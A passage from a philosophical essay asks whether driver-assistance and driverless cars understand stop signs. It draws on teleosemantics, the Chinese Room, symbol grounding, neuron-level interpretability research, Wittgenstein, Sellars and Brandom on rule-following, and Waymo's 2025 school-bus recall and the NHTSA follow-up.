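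The billboard is a better case because the picture really did contain a stop sign, which the car recognised correctly and then treated as though it governed the road. Even if this was also an illusion, like a painted door that someone tries to open, people recover from such illusions by using other things they see or know. Someone who reaches the painted door feels a flat wall and gives up. The Tesla stopped even though, as it approached, its cameras had an ever better view of the frame around the picture and of an officer who, as Jalopnik remarks, would have been about 20 feet tall.

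This suggests a more defensible second premise, that a driver who understood stop signs would have corrected the error once there was clear evidence against it. The car failed to do so during a single approach. Its braking again on later drives is weaker evidence, since a driver-assistance network generally doesn't learn between software updates. A person unable to form new memories might repeat a mistake every day and still understand what a stop sign is.

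Even under the revised premise, the car's needless stops might reflect caution rather than a lack of understanding. Tesla's owner's manual page, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, warns that the feature attempts to stop at all traffic lights and may stop at green ones, unless the driver confirms that the car should continue. Engineers evidently preferred needless stops to missed ones. They may also have set a low threshold for counting something as a stop sign, so that the car would brake even when most of the evidence was against it. A nervous learner who brakes for anything red might still understand the signs as well as the instructor does. The feature was still in beta in 2021, and Business Insider reported that owners had also seen their cars mistake the sun for a red light.

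### Fewer errors without more understanding

If errors count as evidence against understanding, then removing them should count as evidence for it. This is awkward for the argument from errors, because engineers can reduce errors by adding memory to a commercial car without changing the recognition network's weights or giving the car any information about cross traffic or right of way. By the calculation above, memory reduces the success of the sticker method from 57% to about 7%.

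A car with memory, like a competent driver, treats a stop sign as still applying after a van has hidden it from view. This could be called a small piece of understanding. But the software stores whatever the detector labels as a sign, even a picture in an advertisement, so the memory that helps the car when a real sign is hidden can also make it respond to a false one. Knowing what stop signs are for would help with both problems, because it gives a driver a reason to look twice at an octagon on an advertisement, or at a busy junction where the only sign is unreadable.

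In a Belgian road test, a different failure occurred after a car had read a sign correctly. The road-safety group Johanna.be tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in zones with a limit of 30 km/h. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones and drove at 50 km/h moments after correctly identifying a 30 km/h sign. Claims Journal's headline, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), describes this as misreading, but in Landymore's account the car read the sign correctly and made the mistake afterwards. The error shows that a car can recognise a sign and still not do what it requires, but it doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, because outdated map data might have overridden the sign.

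Errors are better evidence about which rule a system is following. In 2020 the fan site Tesla North described two videos of the same stop sign feature. In *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site*, the car correctly stops for a sign held by a construction worker. In *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign*, the car follows a vehicle with a stop sign attached to the back and distinguishes that sign from a real one. From these two videos alone, a viewer might conclude that the software could tell which signs applied to the car.

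A much simpler rule, stopping for any stop sign that stays still relative to the road, would also explain the two successes. It would make the car stop for the billboard too, which the other explanation doesn't account for. The car braked there on several drives, so a random error is unlikely.

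## When a state inside a network represents a stop sign

Suppose someone swaps the labels "stop" and "yield" throughout a sign classifier's training data, so that every octagon is labeled "yield". Training works as before, because the swap only changes which output counts as correct for each of the two signs. If the engineers also swap the two outputs' random starting weights, every number in the training run stays the same, except that the two outputs trade places. If they don't, the effect is the same as starting from a different, equally likely set of random weights.

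If engineers swap the names "stop" and "yield" in their list of outputs, the finished network sorts pictures just as well, but the output named "yield" responds to octagons. No test of the network alone could reveal the swap. On this argument, the output therefore has no meaning of its own, only the meaning it has for the engineers who read the list.

This is right about the name, but names are arbitrary in any language. German speakers who call poison "Gift" are still talking about poison. The swap changes what people call the output, but the same signs still produce it. The state behind the name could still represent stop signs, though something other than the name would have to make it do so.

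Here, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can therefore be wrong about it. A state that is merely correlated with stop signs doesn't meet this definition. Smoke is correlated with fire, but it doesn't represent fire in this sense, because smoke without fire isn't an error.

### What the brakes add

In a car, the classifier's output goes to a planner that controls the brakes. If the engineers swap the "stop" and "yield" labels but leave the planner alone, the car halts at every yield sign and treats stop signs as yield signs. If they swap the names in the planner too, the car drives as it did before. The choice of names still doesn't matter, but the two states now differ whether or not anyone reads the list of labels, because only one of them makes the car stop.

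If a state inside the network makes a car brake, that effect gives the state a little meaning. But the state could just as well represent a red light or a pedestrian, since cars brake for those too. The effect also doesn't explain how the state could be wrong. When a car brakes for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, every connection between camera and brakes may be working as built, so calling the stop a mistake requires some standard for what the state is supposed to respond to.

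### Functions that a state can fail to perform

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked to functions for that standard. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Such accounts treat functional norms as descriptive facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, so nobody has to issue instructions.

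In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske begins his account of representation with indication. The needle of a working fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is in the tank. A stuck needle doesn't, but it still has the function of indicating fuel, so it misrepresents the level if it points to "full" when the tank isn't full. People gave the gauge that function, but in an animal, learning can give a state its function. The state becomes connected to a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition becomes its function. Training an end-to-end driving network looks much like this. A state that correlates with octagons acquires strong connections to braking because human drivers braked where there were octagons.

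In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things and will swallow an air-gun pellet as readily as a fly. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the snap therefore means something like "food there", and it is false when the thing is a pellet. If the state meant "small, dark, moving thing", it would be true of the pellet as well.

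The same puzzle arises for the car, whose state could mean "stop sign" or "red octagon, real or pictured". Millikan's account favours "stop sign", because braking serves its purpose only where a real sign governs the junction. Dretske's account allows either reading, because octagons and stop signs appeared together in training, and either could explain why the state became connected to braking.

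What the state means affects what an engineer should repair. If it means "stop sign", it was false when the car's camera picked up the billboard, and the detector is at fault. But the state was true if it means "red octagon, real or pictured", in which case the fault is in whatever let an octagon alone stop the car.

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories. Philosophers still disagree about how serious it is. The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the problem. The blogger thought Dretske, Millikan and others had made important progress.

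These theories also make meaning depend on the past, which *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (Godfrey-Smith, 1998) identifies as a source of controversy. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, the car would drive identically, but on these theories the new network's states would have no functions and so would represent nothing. Many people find that hard to accept. It matters less for actual fleets, since engineers copy the weights from a trained network because those weights worked.

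### Whether the labels settle it

The training labels can distinguish between the two readings only if the data include pictured signs, such as stop signs on billboards. If the labellers marked these "stop", the network was trained to respond to them and its response to a billboard is not an error, but if they marked them as background, it is. If the data contain no pictured signs, both readings assign the same label to every training image, so the loss and every adjustment to the weights are the same on either reading. The labellers may have had real signs in mind, but their intentions affect the network only through the labels.

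Those intentions arguably determine the function anyway, as a manufacturer's intentions determine what a fuel gauge is for. But the meaning then comes from people, as in the renaming argument.

Records of driving contain more information. Drivers don't brake for stop signs pictured on billboards, so a network trained to imitate them has a higher loss if it does, provided the recordings include such billboards. Reinforcement learning also trains the network on the consequences of stopping in the wrong place. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues similarly that some language models, particularly those adjusted using human feedback, have the right kind of causal history for their states to be about things in the world. This argument is harder to apply to cars because much of their reinforcement learning takes place in simulation, where every stop sign is a picture.

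If a classifier was trained only on labelled, cropped images of real signs, nothing seems to determine whether its internal state means "stop sign" or "red octagon, real or pictured". The state may have no meaning as precise as either.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle would have rejected the whole attempt to find meaning in a program, whatever its history. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. The argument runs roughly as follows:

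1. The person in the room answers written Chinese questions by following the rulebook, which identifies characters only by their shapes.
2. The answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. The person understands no Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing, as far as the program goes, that the person lacks.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

A clerk in Searle's Chinese room could also run the sign classifier by hand. The clerk would receive a sheet of numbers, multiply and add them according to a very long list of weights, and write "14", the German benchmark's code for a stop sign. The clerk need not know that the numbers came from a photograph. Searle wrote in 1980 that his car and his adding machine understood nothing because "they are not in that line of business", though cars then had no software for recognizing signs.

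The systems reply is that the person is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do every calculation mentally. The system would then be entirely inside someone who still understood no Chinese, so no part of it could understand Chinese either.

That last step is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole person lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of a person's neurons is conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, the person might still understand English but not Chinese. Searle's stronger point was that the only reason to credit the system with understanding was its good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers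 are enough. Neither side has shown whether the system understands.

The robot reply is closer to driving. According to this reply, a robot would understand if it had a computer inside it, with a camera for input and motors for output. Searle noted that its proponents concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, since they add causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only follows the rules. In the car, the clerk would sit in a windowless compartment and send out numbers that worked the brakes.

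The clerk is certainly ignorant, but this shows that the car lacks understanding only if the clerk must share any understanding the car has. That is the same doubtful assumption as before. Representation also doesn't require understanding. A fuel gauge can misrepresent the level in a tank without understanding fuel, so a car could have a state that represents stop signs even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

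### Getting out of the dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked the narrower question of how symbols inside a machine could have meaning that didn't depend on human readers. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, without end.

His proposed solution starts with two kinds of non-symbolic internal state. "Iconic" representations are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and they let a system judge how alike two views are. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably separate one category from others. A neural network could learn these from images paired with their names, which closely resembles how engineers now train sign classifiers. Names connected to the world in this way can then be combined. Someone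 who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after reading that it is a horse with stripes. In the same way, a system with separate states for stop signs and school buses could recognise the folding sign on a bus from a description.

Harnad did not think recognition alone gave a name meaning. Until names can combine into statements, he wrote, they are "just an inert taxonomy". The German benchmark's 43 classes are such a taxonomy. A classifier can output "stop", but not a statement such as "the stop sign belongs to the other lane".

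The internal states of a car with cameras and brakes depend on light from real signs and affect how the car moves past them, so they aren't defined only by other symbols, as words in a dictionary are. If the car also has a planner that combines the sign with a lane and a position, it has begun to do more than classify. But anyone who accepts Searle's answer to the robot reply, that a clerk inside the robot could process the same symbols without understanding them, would still say the car doesn't understand the sign.

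Cameras also don't determine what a network's state refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding, including sensorimotor grounding, which connects a word or concept to sensory states in the same system, and referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for. Harnad's proposal provides sensorimotor grounding by connecting the name "stop sign" to a visual state, but it doesn't explain why that state is about stop signs rather than octagons or patterns of light on the sensor. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a body and several senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

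### Reading a state and altering it

Experiments can test whether a state correlates with stop signs and whether the system uses it, but they can't establish what the state is supposed to respond to. To test the correlation, researchers run many images through a trained network and record its activations, the numbers that its neurons output. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each image contained a stop sign. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations carry that information. Careful researchers also train a probe on the activations of an untrained network for comparison, because some information in an image survives even random processing.

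A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on planted shortcuts, the earlier layers still carried useful information that the last layers mostly didn't use. Researchers test for use with an intervention, which means changing the state while keeping everything else the same. They might set an activation to zero, or raise it to the level it normally has when a sign is in view, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

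A toy network shows the difference. Its activation a equals 1 when an octagon is visible, and its activation b equals 1 when a junction is visible. The car brakes when 4a − 2 is above zero.

| Scene | Alteration | a | b | 4a − 2 | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at a junction | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Stop sign at a junction | b set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Stop sign at a junction | a set to 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | No |
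| Open road | None | 0 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Open road | a set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

A probe could read both activations perfectly, and both are correlated with stop signs where the signs stand at junctions, but only activation a affects the brakes. The last row also comes close to a misrepresentation, because the car brakes for a sign that isn't there. The result would be less clear in a real network, because altering an activation can create a combination of activations that no image produces.

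### Single neurons and single concepts

Such experiments are easier if one neuron carries one concept. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that what networks learn is often misaligned with the natural variables of the thing they model, so a network might have no single state for stop signs. Many researchers long thought that single neurons could not be interpreted. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

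Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He blames the tangle in Inception v1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools for examining it. After he improved the design in ordinary ways, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not mix unrelated ones.

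Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. "Cat face or car front" and "V shape" both describe what the neuron responded to in ordinary photographs, just as "stop sign, real or pictured" and "red octagon" can describe the same images in the octagon puzzle. But researchers can distinguish between the two descriptions of the neuron by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

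The retrained network shows that an image network can be this readable, but not that the network in a given car is. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on what counts as one concept. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function when he counts positive and negative activations separately. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' workings.

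Stronger evidence has since come from altering neurons, though in language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). But the researchers found that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

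The share of neurons that matter may be too optimistic a measure for large models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed each of 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel.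 The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activated it did not mention John. Millikan's advice to look at how a system uses a state works well here.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

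Engineers could run the same tests on a driving network. They would look for a state that rises when the network sees a real stop sign, lower it to see whether the car drives on, and raise it on an open road to see whether the car brakes. They would then show the network a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. If the state rose just as much and the car braked, they would have found a state the car uses as a signal to stop. They would still have to decide whether it represents "stop sign" and is wrong about the billboard, or represents "red octagon" and is right. If a second state responded to the billboard's frame and kept the car from braking, the two states together would distinguish real signs from pictured ones, which the first could not do alone.

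## Following a rule and merely behaving as it requires

If engineers established that a state inside a car's network represents stop signs, they would know what the car responds to, but not whether it follows the rule about stopping or only behaves as the rule requires. A car that stalls at the line behaves as the rule requires, and so does a driver who stops there to let a passenger out. To follow the rule, a driver has to stop because of it. Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction in 1785 with the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price, but only because it is good for business.

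A trained car is harder to classify than one that happens to stall at a stop sign. The sign causes the trained car to brake, and the rule is part of the explanation, since the car learned to copy human drivers who were mostly obeying the rule. Philosophers dispute whether this is the kind of explanation that following a rule requires.

### Wittgenstein's signpost

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a rule to a signpost. The post itself doesn't settle whether to walk the way its finger points or the opposite way. Someone could add the instruction "follow the finger", but a reader could misread that too, along with any further instruction. If following a rule always required interpreting it first, nobody could begin to follow one.

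Wittgenstein also imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and gets every number right up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. The pupil believes he is going on as before. His earlier answers fit "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" equally well. Any finite record of behaviour fits many rules that differ only in cases that haven't come up yet.

Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that the pupil's rule can't be whatever he is disposed to do, including in those later cases, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If a car's rule were whatever the car is disposed to do, the car could never break it.

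Wittgenstein considered the suggestion that a person who follows a signpost has merely been trained to react to it in a certain way, and now does so. He objected that this explains how the reaction came about but not what following the sign consists in. He held that a person follows a signpost only where there is "a regular use of sign-posts, a custom". People teach the use to newcomers, correct one another and appeal to it in disputes. Engineers correct cars that misread signs, but people also correct clocks that run fast, so being corrected probably doesn't make a car a participant in the custom.

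### Sellars on giving reasons

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described behaviour that falls between conforming to a rule by accident and obeying it. His example was bees, whose turns and wiggles form a dance that directs other bees to food. Bees don't intend the dance, but its steps aren't accidental, because natural selection favoured bees whose steps fitted the pattern. Similarly, when a driving network learned by imitation, training favoured the weights that made it brake at stop signs. It therefore brakes there partly because doing so fits a pattern, although it has no idea of the pattern.

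Sellars thought knowledge required more than reliable responses. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that calling a state knowledge does more than describe it; it places the state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. His example is a necktie seller whose shop has just installed electric lights. The seller calls a blue tie green, and a neighbour takes him outside to show him the mistake. Afterwards he can still say how the tie looks, but he has learned that the look is a good reason for a claim about colour only in some kinds of light. On Sellars's view, someone without that sort of background knowledge can't report that a tie is green, however reliably they say "green" at the right moments.

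### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, made the same point with a parrot. Suppose a trainer has taught it to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person would. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom argues that the parrot still doesn't have the concept of red, because it doesn't treat "that's red" as following from "that's scarlet", as implying "that's coloured", or as ruling out "that's green". Its squawk is only a reliable response, like the rusting of iron in damp air, which nobody takes to show that iron classifies the air as damp.

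A person who calls something red makes a commitment. Others can ask what entitles them to say so, and can hold them to whatever follows from the claim. A concept's inferential role is what counts as evidence for applying it and what follows from applying it. For "that is a stop sign", the role includes at least the following:

1. Grounds. The usual one is a red octagon with the word STOP on a post facing the driver. An octagon covered in snow will do, and so will a map or a passenger's warning about a sign behind a tree.
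2. Consequences. Drivers on this road have to stop here, even when nobody is coming. The driver behind should expect it, and anyone who drives straight through has broken the law. It also follows that the sign is not a yield sign.
3. Exceptions. Some cancel the duty to stop but leave the sign real, as when a police officer waves traffic through. Others cancel the claim itself, as when the sign turns out to be part of an advertisement or is lying in the back of a road crew's truck.

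Exceptions to a rule can have exceptions. A driver who sees a stop sign should stop, but should go if an officer waves the car on, and should stop if a child then runs into the road. Each new fact reverses the conclusion. Brandom's example is a match that will light if struck, but not in a strong magnetic field, unless something shields it. No list could cover every case, so a driver needs some sense of which considerations override others.

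Like Brandom's parrot, a classifier that outputs "14" for a stop sign has only one kind of ground for the label and draws no consequences from it. A car with a planner does better, because the label leads it to choose a stopping point, wait and decide who goes first. It is still unclear how closely these consequences are connected. A driver who learns that a stop sign is a film prop drops all of them at once, along with the expectation that other drivers will stop. A car that had learned each response separately might keep some after losing others.

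### Animals, infants and drivers on the way home

Many people find it absurd to say that creatures who can't give reasons have no concepts. In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman hid a box behind a screen that then swung backwards. Five-month-old infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood. They apparently expected the box to be in the way, although some psychologists explain the longer looks more simply, for instance by the amount of movement. Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot named Alex to say what differed between two objects. He chose correctly among "colour", "shape" and his word for material far more often than chance, even with unfamiliar objects. His colour words had at least some of the connections that Brandom's parrot lacks.

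Brandom can reply that he is describing a more demanding kind of concept, and that animals manage very well without it. The dispute is then partly about what "concept" means. Susan Hurley offered a more useful answer in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003). She argued that an animal can act for reasons within a limited setting, on what she called islands of practical rationality, even if it can't carry that reasoning over to other settings or put it into words.

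The objection succeeds against the requirement that anyone with a concept be able to state reasons. Stating reasons doesn't guarantee having the concept anyway, since the reason a person or a model gives may not be what produced the action. The objection is much weaker against the idea of an inferential role, because infants and Alex impress people by connecting one thing with another. For a car, then, the test would be whether its response to a stop sign changes as it should when the grounds for stopping or the exceptions change, and over how wide a range of cases.

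A skilled driver can stop at a familiar sign while thinking about dinner, with no rule in mind. Gilbert Ryle showed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) why following a rule can't require thinking about it first. Thinking about a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so it would also require earlier thinking, and so on without end. Wittgenstein likewise wrote that he followed rules "blindly".

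So a car's failure to deliberate doesn't count against its following the rule. The commuter differs from a creature of pure habit in how she responds when something changes. If workers removed the sign last week and she still stops there today, she is stopping out of habit. If an officer waves her through and she goes without thinking, her stopping was already sensitive to reasons.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

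A December 2025 recall provides an unusually well-documented case of a car treating one consideration as overriding another. American school buses stop with red lights flashing and a folding stop sign, called the stop arm, extended from the side. In Texas, where many of the incidents occurred, drivers must wait until the bus starts moving again, its driver signals them to go, or the bus's signals stop.

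Waymo described the fault to the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, its software sometimes classed it as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way while the bus's signals were still active.

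The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first event Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing buses more often. The company updated the software between 5 and 17 November and then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

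The remedy changed the order of priority, so that the car "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stationary for a school bus with active signals. A toy planner shows how a change in prediction could cause a fault that a change in priority repaired. Suppose the planner gives each option a penalty and the car takes the option with the lower one. The penalty for staying is 10 times the estimated probability that the car is impeding a priority vehicle, and the penalty for driving on past active signals is fixed.

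| Software | Judged probability of impeding | Cost of staying | Cost of driving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | Stays |
| After the release | 0.8 | 8 | 6 | Drives on |
| After the remedy | 0.8 | 8 | 20 | Stays |

The numbers are invented and the real software is certainly more complicated. But the recall report likewise dates the features for not impeding others to before August, although the fault appeared only with the new predictions. In the toy version, the order of priority was wrong from the start but did no harm as long as the car rarely classified itself as in the way. As with Wittgenstein's pupil, two different rules can fit the same behaviour: "stay while the lights flash" and "stay while the lights flash, unless you are impeding the bus" differ in practice only when the exception comes up. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles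 by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but that record could not have shown which of the two rules it was following.

A larger penalty may also be the wrong kind of repair. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a rule often gives people both a reason to do something and a reason to disregard certain considerations against it. A driver waiting behind a school bus doesn't weigh the children's safety against the inconvenience to other traffic, because the stop arm excludes inconvenience from the decision. In the toy planner, if penalties added up, a car that judged itself to be impeding three vehicles, each with a probability of 0.8, would face a penalty of 24 for staying and would drive on again. A car that left impeding out of the comparison would stay. Waymo's description of the remedy fits either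 design.

### What happened after the fix

Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed and reported five more incidents to NHTSA in November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the incidents followed a letter Waymo sent on 5 November, the day the update began to roll out. The old software can't explain later violations. The district had counted 19 violations when Waymo announced the recall in December, and School Transportation News reports a total of 24 by the middle of January.

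On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). It also said it would answer the agency's questions, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

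Both statements can be true. The later incidents may have occurred mainly between November and March. A majority after the fix also doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because the fault was active for only about two months before the fix and the period since is much longer. If ten incidents occurred in those two months and twelve in the next ten months, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by about three-quarters. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

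Waymo's reply is also limited, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first known event, and because schools were closed for part of the time since March.

The later incidents may also have other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that in Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote worker wrongly answered "No" to a car's query about whether a school bus had active signals. Even one of the earliest incidents may not fit the explanation in the recall. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a car stopped beside a bus and then drove around its front. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. Even if so, a driver would probably have inferred from other evidence that they had to wait. Students were getting off,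 and the car passed the barrier arm that buses swing out in front to keep children in view.

### A missing reason, a badly ranked one, or neither

The simplest diagnosis is that the cars lacked a reason that any competent driver has. It makes sense to get out of the way of a public bus that is about to pull out, but that is no reason to pass a school bus that is unloading children, because the school bus has stopped traffic on purpose. Someone who knew what the stop arm was for would hardly consider whether they were in the bus's way. The Austin district's letter, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, describes one car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

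The cars did slow or stop in many of these incidents, which counts against this diagnosis. The software may have been responding to the bus's signals, or it may have been applying ordinary caution near a large stationary vehicle, which would have ended as soon as the way ahead looked clear.

Waymo's own account better fits a badly ranked reason, because the software took both considerations into account but gave priority to the wrong one. A learner driver might make the same kind of mistake by passing a stopped school bus out of politeness because the bus driver looked impatient. The instructor would conclude that the learner had put courtesy above the stop arm, not that he had no idea what it meant. By Waymo's account, the cars first made a false judgement, because they had started to classify themselves as impeding buses that were standing still. That error would have been harmless if the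 software had ranked the two considerations correctly.

A sceptic would say that none of this involves reasons. In the recall report, Waymo wrote that the software "reasoned that it should proceed", but people also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims, and argued that the stance is worth adopting wherever it predicts well. To the sceptic, all that happened in August was that one program's output changed and pushed another program past a threshold. Brandom's account gives the sceptic some support. A driver who gets a ticket can admit the mistake, contest the ticket or resolve to do better. The school-bus tickets went to Waymo, and Waymo, rather than its cars, did those things. When people say that the cars ought to have waited, they may mean that someone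 ought to fix the cars, just as, in Sellars's example, saying that a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour really means that someone ought to fix the clock.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Engineers could test in simulation whether the old software lacked a reason or ranked it badly. They would show the software the same stopped bus many times, gradually raising the judged probability that the car is impeding the bus until the car drives on, then repeat the test with the bus's signals off. If the car drives on at a higher probability when the signals are on, the software gives the signals some weight, but too little. If the threshold is the same in both tests, the signals have no effect once the car has stopped, and the reason was missing.

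That wouldn't show whether the car takes account of the rule's purpose. A further test could use a bus whose lights have failed while children are getting off. The bus would need to hide the space where a child might be walking, because most cars would brake for a child in plain view.

The sceptic's view is harder to test. No result could count against its strongest form, because that form denies that anything a machine does could amount to having a reason. A more modest, testable version holds that the cars have a collection of separate responses that merely look like reasons from outside. If a single consideration, such as "people may be crossing here under protection", governs the car's behaviour, then correcting its priority for school buses should also help when a crossing guard holds up a paddle, or when a bus driver with broken lights holds up a hand. If engineers have to repair each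 of these cases separately, the modest sceptic is right about that car, and its islands, in Hurley's terms, would be very small.

Some of the relevant records already exist. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions about other road users, with an explanation of each decision. It also asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a better basis for a violation rate than mileage. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025, 12 citations in seven weeks come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but very few of those miles led past a stopped school bus.

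The predictions are the most revealing evidence about the incidents after the fix. If a car predicted that it was impeding the bus and still drove on, the fix either didn't correct the order of priority or corrected it only up to a point, as a larger penalty would. If the car made no such prediction, the ranking that Waymo repaired can't have caused the incident, and engineers would have to look for a signal that the car missed or didn't use.

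## Understanding as knowledge of what depends on what

The proposed tests of the school-bus software change one thing, such as the bus's signals, and check whether the car's behaviour changes as it should. Many philosophers similarly think of understanding as a grasp of what depends on what. On this view, a driver who understands why a junction has a stop sign can tell what would change if the sign, the traffic or the visibility were different.

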